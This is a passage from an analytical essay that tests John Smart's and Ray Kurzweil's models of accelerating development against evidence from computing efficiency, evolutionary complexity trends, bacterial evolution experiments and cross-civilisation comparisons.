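The values for the chip are slightly too high because some of the 575 watts goes to the card's memory and fans. This error is tiny compared with the effect of the choice of boundary, which changes Phi by more than seven orders of magnitude. If we counted only the top micrometre of silicon, which contains the transistors, Phi would be about 3 × 10^12. The card would then already be past Smart's threshold for autonomous computers, although changing the boundary doesn't make it any more autonomous.

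A chip can't work without a circuit board, a power supply and cooling, so the rack is a more sensible unit. The rack's Phi is less than twice the table's value for society. If we redo Smart's calculation with that ratio, computers would need about 280 million years to repeat 500 million years of evolution, compared with his estimate of 50 years.

The value for society has the same problem. Fifty watts per kilogram comes to 3 kilowatts for a person weighing 60 kilograms, which is close to the world's energy use per person, so the calculation must include only the mass of human bodies. But most of that energy flows through vehicles, factories and buildings. Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that human-made objects weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. If we include them, society's Phi falls to about 170, less than a fifth of the value for plants.

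Even galaxies don't have an obvious boundary. Chaisson gives the Andromeda galaxy a Phi of about 0.3 based on its visible disk, but about 0.05 if the mass includes dark matter. Including dark matter typically reduces the value for normal galaxies tenfold.

*A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) gives values for technology that are much closer to those for whole machines, ranging from about 10^5 for early industrial engines to 10^7.5 for jet aircraft, with modern technological society at about 10^6.5. Chaisson concludes that human brains, society and technical devices now have comparable values. This removes the huge jump from society to computers on which Smart based his forecast.

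Chaisson also disagrees with Smart about prediction. He writes that it seems inevitable that something will supplant humanity as the most complex system known, but he calls the path of cosmic evolution unpredictable and is sceptical of attempts to forecast the future. Smart uses Chaisson's data as evidence of a developmental sequence, while Chaisson interprets the same data as the result of both chance and natural selection.

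### Energy per computation since 1946

The evidence for efficiency is much stronger. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations a machine could do with a given amount of energy doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. This trend is called Koomey's law.

The table compares three leading machines that happen to use similar amounts of power, though their calculations differ. ENIAC added ten-digit decimal numbers, the Cray-1 used 64-bit numbers, and the Nvidia rack's figure is for 32-bit numbers. The Cray-1 and Nvidia figures are peak speeds.

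| Machine | Power | Mass | Phi | Calculations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1946) | 150 kW | 27 tonnes | 6 × 10^4 | 0.03 |
| Cray-1 (1976) | 115 kW | 5 tonnes | 2 × 10^5 | 1,400 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (2025) | 120 kW | 1.36 tonnes | 9 × 10^5 | 4.8 × 10^10 |

Both of Smart's claims are correct about direction, but the two increases differ greatly in size. Calculations per joule rose more than a trillionfold in 79 years, while Phi rose about 16-fold. If Phi kept growing at that rate, it would take about another 400 years to reach 10^12 for whole machines.

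Efficiency has been improving more slowly since about 2000. According to New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026), Koomey later found that efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years after 2000, and a 2024 study of high-performance machines found a doubling time of 2.29 years for 2008 to 2023.

The end of Dennard scaling explains much of this. When engineers could lower the voltage with each generation, the energy per switch halved about every 16 months. If the voltage stays the same, that energy takes about four years to halve. Actual progress has been between these two rates, partly because engineers have also designed more efficient circuits.

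Slower improvement is still consistent with Smart's prediction that computing becomes denser and more efficient. But he also writes of "accelerating" efficiency when he extends the trend into the far future, and the record since 2000 contradicts that.

Recent gains in efficiency depend heavily on the type of calculation. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by how many 64-bit calculations they do per joule. Its leader did 62.7 billion in June 2022 and 72.7 billion in June 2025, a gain of 16 per cent in three years. At 32 bits, the RTX 5090 does about 180 billion calculations per joule, the same as the older RTX 4090. AI chips have improved more at low precision. Between Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, the number of 8-bit calculations per joule rose by about 60 per cent, and the B200 can also do 4-bit calculations twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Smart's claim is about a "standardized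 computation", but he doesn't say what the standard is. If it is 64-bit arithmetic, efficiency has nearly stalled in the last few years, but if a 4-bit operation counts as much as an 8-bit one, progress has been rapid.

Physics limits this trend for ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The RTX 5090 uses about 5.5 × 10^−12 joules for each 32-bit calculation, nearly two billion times as much. But a calculation erases many bits. If we assume it erases 1,000, the gap shrinks to a factor of about two million, or 21 doublings of efficiency. If each doubling takes 2.3 to 2.6 years, computers would reach the limit in the 2070s.

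Engineers could in principle get below Landauer's limit with reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information. Smart expects progress to level off eventually, so a halt at the limit would be consistent with his model. If progress stopped in the 2030s and did not resume for decades, while computers still used hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the limit, that would be strong evidence against his model.

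But continued progress gives his wider theory little support, because companies would save energy anyway to save money. Engineers spent two centuries making steam engines more efficient for the same reason.

### What the growth of data centres says about density

Computing's total energy use has risen even though each computation needs less energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's supply, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. This growth doesn't contradict a claim about energy per computation, because people may use much more computing when it becomes cheaper.

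A slightly different version of Smart's claim fits the evidence poorly, though. According to web3.lu, he holds that the most complex systems use progressively less space, time, energy and matter to create the next level of complexity. If large AI models are the next level, the claim should be tested against the total resources needed to build one. Companies have used more chips and electricity to train each new generation of the largest models, so the use of energy and matter has risen, whereas this version predicts that it should fall.

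The result for space also depends on whether we measure a rack or a whole system. An ordinary data-centre rack uses around 10 kilowatts, and a GB200 NVL72 uses 120, so computing has become denser within the rack. But the leading systems have become larger. ENIAC filled one large room, while companies now train their largest models on tens of thousands of processors spread over whole buildings.

Engineers have practical reasons for packing processors closely together. Signals take less time to travel short distances, and short copper cables use less power than optical links. We can therefore expect density to rise until cooling becomes too difficult or expensive, without assuming a law of cosmic development. To improve on this baseline, Smart would have to predict how dense machines will become, or predict a rise where engineers would not expect one.

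Smart accepts part of this criticism. In Dick and Lupisella, he writes that models of STEM compression must become "much more quantifiable and predictive" before anyone can validate them, and he calls his wider hypothesis a "just so" story. His forecast for Phi has a number but no date, margin of error or rule about which parts of a computer to include. He could fix this fairly easily by choosing, say, the ten fastest supercomputers in 2035, counting the mass of everything inside the computer room, and predicting a range for their average Phi.

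### Black holes as the end point

Smart extends the trend to its physical limit in what he calls the developmental singularity hypothesis. If intelligent systems keep becoming denser and more efficient, he argues, they will eventually resemble black holes. He borrows the physicist Seth Lloyd's idea that a black hole would be the ultimate computer, because sending a signal across it would take about as long as changing a single bit. Time also passes more slowly near a black hole, so an intelligence there could watch the universe's distant future unfold in what seemed to it a short time. Smart thinks technology on Earth might reach this limit in hundreds rather than thousands of years.

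The trend gives little reason to expect this. A black hole requires an extreme concentration of mass. To become one, the Earth would have to shrink to a radius of 9 millimetres, which would make it about 10^27 times as dense as silicon. The mass density of complex systems has hardly changed, even though computers have become a trillion times more efficient. Chaisson notes that stars, planets, bodies and brains all have comparable densities. Silicon is only a little over twice as dense as water, and an AI rack, including the air inside it, is about as dense as water.

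Smart's model also relies on Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes. Universes that make many black holes would then leave more descendants, and Smart adds that intelligent life might influence this process. He reports that Smolin's group had used simple simulations to test about eight of some 20 constants, and that our universe appeared well tuned for producing black holes. He admits that nobody can yet simulate a family tree of universes, and no one has observed a second universe to compare with ours.

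Smart returned to cosmic development in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021). There he describes the end state more loosely, as "black-hole-like domains" in which advanced civilisations might meet and compare what they have learned. This is harder to test because he doesn't say how closely a domain must resemble a black hole.

The hypothesis does make one prediction that astronomers could check. Smart proposes that we have found no sign of other civilisations because they turn inward and leave the visible universe instead of spreading through it. He also argues that they would avoid broadcasting, because a one-way message would make the civilisations that received it more alike. Astronomers should therefore find no deliberate beacons. With better telescopes, they should find planets that leak weak radio signals for a while and then reliably go quiet, soon after machines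 there become more intelligent than their makers.

A single powerful beacon would count against this, and so would clear evidence of a civilisation that had spread across its galaxy. Silence is only weak evidence for it, because we would also hear nothing if intelligent life were extremely rare. Even a planet that went quiet would be hard to interpret, because its inhabitants might have destroyed themselves or moved their broadcasts from radio transmitters to cables, as people on Earth have partly done.

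## Complexity and repetition in biological evolution

Smart and Kurzweil both treat the history of life as a precedent for the history of technology. They also assume that evolution pushes life towards greater complexity, which is hard to show.

### Passive and driven trends

Three billion years ago all life was microbial, and today it includes elephants. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this increase in complexity doesn't require evolution to favour complex life. He imagined a drunk who leaves a bar and staggers at random between its wall and a gutter. The drunk can't pass through the wall, so he always ends up in the gutter. Life likewise began near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, so it could only spread towards greater complexity.

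Suppose 10,000 lineages start at this minimum. In each period, every lineage moves one unit up or down at random, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 periods, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex is nearly 40 above it, while about 800 are at the minimum. The average and the maximum have both risen, although no lineage above the minimum was more likely to rise than to fall. After 400 periods, the average and the maximum are only about twice as far above the minimum as they were after 100, so this kind of trend slows down.

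The biologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages become more complex more often than they become simpler, even when they are far above the minimum complexity. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes another possibility, in which average complexity rises because complex species split more often or die out less often than simple ones. McShea doesn't count this as driven, because the individual lineages don't tend to become more or less complex.

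In *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994), McShea described several ways to distinguish passive trends from driven ones. Researchers can check whether minimum complexity has risen, as it should if a strong drive affects every lineage. It hasn't for life as a whole, since bacteria are still abundant. Researchers can also compare ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases in complexity. Finally, they can examine how complexity spreads within a group that began well above the minimum. Its members should spread about equally in both directions if the trend is passive, because the minimum is too far away to constrain them, but mostly in one direction if the trend is driven.

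McShea had already compared ancestors and descendants in *Evolutionary Change in the Morphological Complexity of the Mammalian Vertebral Column* (1993). He measured how much the vertebrae in a backbone differ from one another and found no clear tendency for the differences to increase. Two years earlier, he had argued that biologists had almost no evidence of a general rise in complexity, and had called for more measurements. According to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025), few biologists responded to that call, and most still believe that complexity generally rises.

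Later studies of backbones reached conclusions that differ from McShea's and from one another's. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) used fossils of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both Gould's random walk and a steady long-term drive. The data better fitted a model in which complexity shifts to a new level a few times. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) covered 1,136 living species and found strong evidence of a trend towards greater complexity.

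Crustaceans show the clearest driven trend. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing Morphological Complexity in Multiple Parallel Lineages of the Crustacea*, compared 12 pairs of extinct groups and their living relatives. The living group had more specialised limbs in 10 or 11 of the pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

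Some groups therefore show a drive, but limbs and backbones are a small part of an animal. *Divergent vertebral formulae* points out that a change in complexity at one level, such as genes or organs, is often a poor guide to changes at another. McShea now favours a weak general drive. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that, unless selection prevents it, an organism's parts tend to become more different from one another simply because each accumulates its own chance changes.

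None of this supports the two models much. A passive trend slows down, so it can't be a precedent for accelerating returns. Its overall result is predictable, as Smart would expect, but it can occur without inherited instructions, as radioactive decay does.

### A clock made of genomes

In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006), the geneticist Alexei Sharov tried to measure how fast complexity has grown, using five data points. His measure of complexity was the length of an organism's DNA, leaving out repeats and parts with no known function. Total length would be a poor measure, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than people do.

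| Group | Billions of years ago | Functional DNA (base pairs) | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 | 500,000 | Smallest known, in parasites |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | About 2 | 2.9 million | Smallest known, in a parasite |
| Worms | 1 | About 73 million | 75% of a roundworm's genome |
| Fish | 0.5 | About 130 million | A third of a pufferfish's genome |
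| Mammals | About 0.1 | 480 million | 15% of a mammal's genome |

On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.97. The line rises 7.8-fold every billion years, or doubles about every 340 million years. Extended backwards, it reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) used the same line, though they gave the doubling time as 376 million years. They concluded that life began around another star and reached the Earth as bacterial spores.

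Sharov expects exponential growth because of feedback much like the kind Kurzweil describes. A gene that makes copying more accurate protects every other gene, new genes mostly arise as altered copies of old ones, and a body with many kinds of cell has more uses for a new gene. But a constant doubling time means ordinary exponential growth, not acceleration. Sharov and Gordon think growth may have been slightly faster than exponential, but their evidence for a dramatic acceleration comes from changing the measure. Mice and humans have about the same amount of functional DNA, so for humans Sharov and Gordon use minds, books and computers instead, and arrive at a doubling time of about 20 years.

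The journal printed its reviewers' objections alongside Sharov's article. Eugene Koonin pointed out that prokaryotes were the only life for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of the record, yet they supply only one data point, and there is no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time. Chris Adami objected to extrapolating the trend, comparing it to using the straight-line fall in his own marathon times to predict when he would break the sound barrier. Sharov replied to Koonin that slower growth among prokaryotes would make life even older. That follows only if growth was no faster before the first prokaryotes than afterwards, which is the point in dispute.

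The result also depends on the choice of points. Sharov used the smallest living genomes for the two oldest groups and the most successful lineages for the rest, and he left out plants, partly because their functional DNA had grown more slowly. He chose the small genomes to avoid exaggerating the age of life. They do this by making the line steeper, which also makes growth look faster than it would with typical bacteria. The largest bacterial genome he cites has 13 million base pairs, 26 times his figure for prokaryotes.

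Newer evidence suggests that Sharov's first point is much too low. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimate that the organism from which all known cells descend lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of about 2.75 million base pairs. Sharov's line gives only about 80,000 at that date. If we replace his first point with their estimate and refit the line, it reaches one base pair about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

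Their figure is uncertain. *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* (Crapitto, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared eight earlier reconstructions and found that no two agreed even moderately well. One conservative estimate gives the ancestor only 80 proteins. At about 1,000 base pairs per gene, this would fit Sharov's line almost exactly. But the estimate probably counts only the proteins that researchers can trace with confidence, since no known free-living cell survives on so few. Sharov could take a complex early ancestor as further evidence that life began elsewhere, but he would have to argue this from the short time available on Earth, because the line itself no longer gives a possible date.

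In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) found a statistical fault even in the original five points. Errors in the dates make a fitted line too flat, which pushes the estimated origin too far back. After they corrected for a typical dating error of 500 million years, the 95 per cent range for the origin just included 4.5 billion years ago.

In *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, Juckett (2026) revives the method using seven measures, including gene number and cell volume, which give an average date for the origin of life of 8.6 billion years ago. The measures are not independent, because they rely on many of the same organisms and dates. Several of the trend lines begin with JCVI-syn3A, an artificial bacterium with a minimal genome, which Juckett uses as a stand-in for life about 4 billion years ago.

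Juckett calls the analysis speculative and defends extrapolation with an example from computing. If we extend the growth in transistors per microprocessor backwards, it reaches one transistor in 1949, close to when the transistor was invented. But computing speed is a counterexample, since its rapid growth began abruptly around 1944, according to Nordhaus's figures.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

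In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould argued that if we could replay the tape of life, small early differences would lead to a very different world, almost certainly without humans. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains how this could work genetically. The order of events matters only when a mutation's effect depends on earlier mutations, as when it helps only cells that already carry certain others.

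Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, answers with cases of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently. In *Evolution* (2010), he adds that the two main groups of prokaryotes each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Such cases show that evolution can repeat itself, but to know how often it does, we would also have to count the features that appeared only once, such as the elephant's trunk and human language.

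Smart sides with Conway Morris. In his chapter in Dick and Lupisella, he predicts that a second Earth-like planet would produce many of the same forms, including the roughly 35 basic animal body plans of the Cambrian period. This is a poor example, because biologists define each body plan by a group that arose only once. Smart also says that such claims must be testable, and suggests Richard Lenski's experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* as a near-term test.

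Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain in 1988. Every day, his team moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. The team also freezes samples regularly, so it can revive ancestors and restart evolution from those points. Much of the evolution that followed was repeated across the populations. All twelve came to grow faster on glucose, developed larger cells and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose.

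The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took 15 years, and that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had done the same.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, considered two explanations for the evolution of citrate use. It might need an extremely rare mutation that could happen at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells already carrying certain earlier mutations. They replayed evolution from frozen samples of the population that had evolved citrate use. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples should have had the same small chance of evolving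 it again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so some preparatory mutation had probably occurred by generation 20,000.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) disputed this in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They kept the bacteria longer in conditions where citrate was the main remaining food, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the change seemed rare only because of how Lenski ran his experiment. Lenski's team accepted the new results but not the conclusion, because the replays had shown that history mattered under the original conditions.

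The two results are compatible. Lenski's flasks receive fresh glucose every day, so a cell that can use a little citrate gains only a small advantage, and cells that use glucose better can outcompete it. Leon and colleagues conclude that the successful population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until this competition eased. When citrate is almost the only food, citrate use evolves repeatedly. Whether evolution repeats itself depends partly on how much advantage a particular trait gives in its environment.

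Thirty years is also very short by evolutionary standards. The twelve populations spent a combined 345 years or so without the ability and evolved it once. If that rate stayed constant, almost any population would acquire it within a few thousand years. Gould's supporters could answer that the rate needn't stay constant, because other mutations may prevent the ability from evolving.

More recent experiments have found both repetition and contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that starving populations acquired many of the same mutations, but that some of these were useful only after others. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020), Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues grew the citrate users with citrate as their only food. The new populations acquired many of the same mutations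 as one another, so improving the ability to use citrate was more repeatable than acquiring it had been.

These results can't confirm or refute Smart's view, because he didn't say beforehand which changes should repeat. He could count larger cells in all twelve flasks as development and citrate use in only one as evolution. To test his view, he could look only at the first 10,000 generations of twelve new populations, list the changes he expects in at least ten of them, and see how many occur.

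### A planet that had to produce observers

Experiments on bacteria can include populations in which a trait fails to evolve, but the history of life on Earth can't include comparable failures, because anyone who studies it lives on a planet where evolution produced observers. Even if this happens on only one planet in a billion, every observer will look back on a past that led to observers.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, typically, than a star lasts. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all. These times are surprisingly close, because the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically took far less time than a star lasts, we should probably have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes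 far longer, it nearly always fails to appear, and in the few cases where it succeeds, it tends to appear late.

In his model, intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each with an expected waiting time much longer than the planet's habitable period, T. The chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to t^n. On the rare planets where all the steps occur, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through T. If the Earth has about a billion habitable years left, humans appeared 82 per cent of the way through T, which suggests four or five hard steps.

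The steps also look evenly spaced, however hard each one is. If one step takes 100 billion years on average and the next takes 1,000 billion, only about one in 8,000 planets that stay habitable for 5 billion years will complete both. On those planets, the steps occur on average after 1.7 and 3.3 billion years, although the second is ten times as hard. People there would see a regular series of stages in their past and might well think it was inevitable, even though almost every similar planet had failed to complete the steps. The same could be true of the stages in Smart's model.

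Smart responds to this problem by arguing that if the universe develops like an embryo, intelligence is one of its normal products, and we shouldn't treat ourselves as random observers. He then writes, "Let us grant that bias exists and move on." But he assumes cosmic development in order to dismiss an objection to the evidence for it.

Biologists have better reasons to doubt Carter's conclusion. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Daniel Mills and colleagues question his assumption that life evolves independently of its star and planet, and propose that there may have been no hard steps. Complex animals need oxygen, for example, so they could not have appeared until the atmosphere contained enough of it. Humans may have arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. A step that seems to have happened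 only once may also have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or being outcompeted by the first.

If they are right, human-like life is more predictable than Carter thought, though they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. This would support Smart's view, but we can't tell from one planet whether its oxygen rose on a typical schedule. A planetary timetable would be more plausible if astronomers found that other Earth-like planets usually have oxygen-rich air when they are old but not when they are young. Microbes on Mars with a genetic system unlike ours would suggest that the origin of life, at least, isn't a hard step. If the microbes shared our genetic code, we would learn little about this, since life could have spread between the planets, or reached both from outside as Sharov and Gordon expect.

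### Have human brain genes slowed down?

Smart also made a biological prediction that researchers could check without another planet. He thinks that every kind of system produces fewer new forms as it matures, and calls the end of this process terminal differentiation. His examples include marine animal families, which emerged fastest in the Cambrian, and the lack of new basic body plans since then. The second example partly reflects how biologists classify animals. They give the highest ranks to groups that split off long ago, so a lineage that began 20 million years ago can't yet count as a new body plan, however unusual it looks.

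He proposed that genetic change in the human brain slowed once our ancestors could pass on tools and language, perhaps two million years ago, because cultural change then took its place. He cited studies by Wang and colleagues (2006) and Bakewell and colleagues (2007) as evidence that brain genes had changed more slowly in humans than in chimpanzees, and expected further research to settle the question within a few years.

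The evidence he cited is narrower than his claim. Wang and colleagues found slower change in the proteins that brain genes encode. Bakewell and colleagues studied nearly 14,000 genes of all kinds and found that natural selection had favoured changes in fewer of them in humans than in chimpanzees. They suggested a simpler explanation than culture, which is that early human populations were smaller and selection is less effective in smaller populations. Khaitovich and colleagues (2005) had reported the opposite for brain genes, with more changes in humans than in chimpanzees.

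Much of evolution also changes when and where genes are active, rather than the proteins they encode. Pollard and colleagues (2006) found a stretch of 118 base pairs, active in the developing brain, that differs in only two places between chimpanzees and chickens. Humans have acquired 18 changes in it since their line split from the chimpanzee line. Dennis and colleagues (2012) dated one human-specific copy of SRGAP2, a gene that affects connections between brain cells, to about 2.4 million years ago, not long before Smart's proposed slowdown.

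Fossils are even harder to reconcile with an early slowdown. Two million years ago our ancestors' brains were about half the size of ours, and doubling their size almost certainly required genetic changes. Smart could move the slowdown to about 300,000 years ago, when brains had reached roughly their present size. Even so, Pinson and colleagues (2022) reported that a change in one protein, TKTL1, gives modern humans more brain cells than Neanderthals had, although other researchers have since found the Neanderthal version in some people alive today.

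## Independent inventions and separate civilisations

If technology develops in a fixed order, societies that never met should pass through similar stages. The Americas provide the most direct historical test of this because they were isolated from Eurasia after the ice age. Kremer used that isolation to test whether larger populations innovate faster, and we can use it to compare what people in the two regions invented and in what order. The isolation wasn't quite complete, since Norse settlers lived briefly in Newfoundland.

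Smart's five platforms are too broad for the comparison, because every human society belongs to the fourth. A defender has to name finer stages, such as farming, cities, states and writing. The prediction would fail if large farming populations had lived in the Americas for thousands of years without building cities or states, or if inventions had appeared there in an order unrelated to the order elsewhere. When one invention requires another, as the integrated circuit requires the transistor, their order doesn't count as evidence. Fire, stone blades and sewing don't count either, because the first settlers brought them to the Americas.

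### Three sequences compared

People in the Americas reached several of the same stages. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) report in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions across both hemispheres. Cities and states followed in Mexico and the Andes, and people in Mexico invented writing without a Eurasian model. The dates in the table are approximate.

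| Development | Southwest Asia | Mexico and Central America | Central Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9000 BC | 8000 BC | 8000 BC |
| Smelting or casting metal | 5000 BC | AD 650 | First millennium BC |
| Cities | 3500 BC | 500 BC | 2600 BC, on a loose definition |
| Writing | 3300 BC | 300 BC or earlier | None |
| Wheeled transport | 3500 BC | None | None |
| Smelted iron | Common by 1000 BC | None | None |

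Farming came before cities in all three regions, but this is a poor test of whether technology develops in a fixed order, because large cities need farmed food. The order of metalworking and writing is a better test because neither requires the other. In Southwest Asia, smelting came more than a thousand years before writing. In Mexico and Central America, writing came at least 900 years before metalworking, and the city of Teotihuacan grew to about 100,000 people without metal tools. The Inca had bronze and ruled perhaps ten million people, but they kept records on knotted cords called quipus. Societies in both hemispheres became larger and more organised, as a weak prediction about direction alone requires, but they did not develop metalworking and writing in a single order.

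### Why were there no carts or iron?

Archaeologists have found no carts, potter's wheels or smelted iron in the pre-Columbian Americas. People in Mexico made small animal figures on wheels, so they understood how wheels work.

A defender of these models can argue that the Andes lacked iron because too little time had passed. In Southwest Asia, iron came into widespread use about 4,000 years after copper was first smelted. On that timetable, Andean smiths would not have made iron until after AD 3000. The same argument doesn't explain the lack of carts in the Americas. Carts appeared in Southwest Asia about 5,500 years after farming, so on the same timetable they should have appeared in the Americas by about 2500 BC.

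The usual explanation for the absence of carts in the Americas is that no animals there were strong enough to pull them. Shin and colleagues favour a version of this, noting that llamas could carry loads but not warriors. The historian Richard Bulliet lent it some independent support in 1975, when he argued that merchants in the Middle East had largely abandoned carts in the first millennium AD because pack camels were cheaper. A wheelbarrow needs no animal, however, and would have been useful to American builders, who moved enormous amounts of earth and stone by hand. But wheelbarrows became common in Europe only around the thirteenth century, more than 4,000 years after Europeans began using carts, so people can go without a simple and useful device for a very long time.

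The claim remains testable if its defender states explanations like these as general conditions that could fail. For example, "farmers with strong draught animals develop carts" has a counterexample. People in the West African savannah had oxen, donkeys and horses, and traded with people who knew about wheels, but they made little use of carts before colonial rule. The defender could add that carts also need good roads or cheap timber, but if they can add a condition for every missing invention, the claim can no longer be tested.

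### One dimension of social complexity

Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records, lets researchers compare many more societies. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) chose 30 places across ten world regions. For each place, they recorded which independent political unit, or polity, controlled it at the turn of each century, in some cases from 9600 BC to AD 1900. This produced 414 polities, though Shin and colleagues count 285 different ones, some of which appear several times.

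Turchin and colleagues coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the nine scores that varies most between societies. This sum accounted for 77 per cent of the total variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.74 between any two characteristics. If the nine characteristics were unrelated, it would have accounted for about 11 per cent.

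They also left out one region at a time and predicted each of its characteristics from the other eight characteristics, using relationships fitted to the other regions. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, the best of any region, and 0.74 for South America. This is good evidence that similar features go together even in societies that developed separately. But the North American score comes from only 11 polities and the South American score from five, and the predictions for one South American characteristic scored −24.6, far worse than guessing the average.

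Some of the agreement is unsurprising because three of the nine characteristics measure size, and a ruler with a million subjects needs more officials than a village chief. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of variables could give a different picture, since some Aboriginal Australian societies with little hierarchy have very complicated rules about who can marry whom. The result also shows only which features occur together, while testing a developmental model requires knowing which came first. Writing and money could be highly correlated even if two regions acquired them in opposite orders.

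In Seshat's records, complexity usually rose over time, though it often fell, sometimes steeply. Turchin and colleagues see signs of a driven trend in McShea's sense. They suggest that war drove it, because larger and better organised societies tended to defeat their neighbours.

### Missing records and borrowed ideas

About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 data were missing, mostly for small and early societies. Turchin and colleagues estimated each missing value from the society's other features and added a random error, making 20 versions of the data. Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe objected to this method and to the choice of variables. Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that the results held up under different assumptions about the missing data, and that asking experts to guess the values would introduce worse biases. Their best defence is the test on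 omitted regions, which used only societies with complete records. Coding decisions did undermine a later Seshat study, whose findings on religion the researchers retracted in 2021 after critics pointed out that they had treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that a society had none.

The cases also aren't independent, which is a harder problem. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to an early comparison of societies because neighbours may share a custom that one copied from the other or that both inherited. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used Seshat's own data to follow 46 military technologies in 373 polities, and found signs of extensive copying. Places near the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, tended to gain more of these technologies, as did societies whose languages were related to those of well-armed peoples. Dozens of Eurasian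 societies may therefore amount to only a few independent trials. World population also helped to predict military technology, as Kremer's model would suggest, but a polity's own size and the quality of its government did not.

This makes the American cases especially valuable, but they fit the pattern least well. Shin and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data and found that societies typically grew first in population and territory, then improved their writing, record-keeping and money, and then grew again. They think size eventually creates problems that only better information can solve. Nearly every Old World region in the sample went through the middle phase of improving information, but the American regions did not. Most American societies stayed below the size at which that phase usually begins, and the Inca grew past that size with very little of what Seshat counts as writing or money.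 The best evidence for a common sequence therefore comes mostly from societies that could copy one another, though the sample has only six American locations and leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, who might change the result.

Researchers also disagree about whether history has distinct stages. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes an influential 1962 scheme that divided societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, but that critics thought far too simple. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) grouped 271 societies in the Seshat database by similarity and found two broad types with five subtypes. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters, but they suspect that these arise partly because Seshat's records begin at different levels of complexity in different places. Clusters that arise this way would reflect the surviving evidence more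 than any stage of development.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best model, the main causes of growing complexity were more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, neither of which existed in the Americas before Columbus.

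### Inventing the same thing at the same time

Inventors have often arrived at the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

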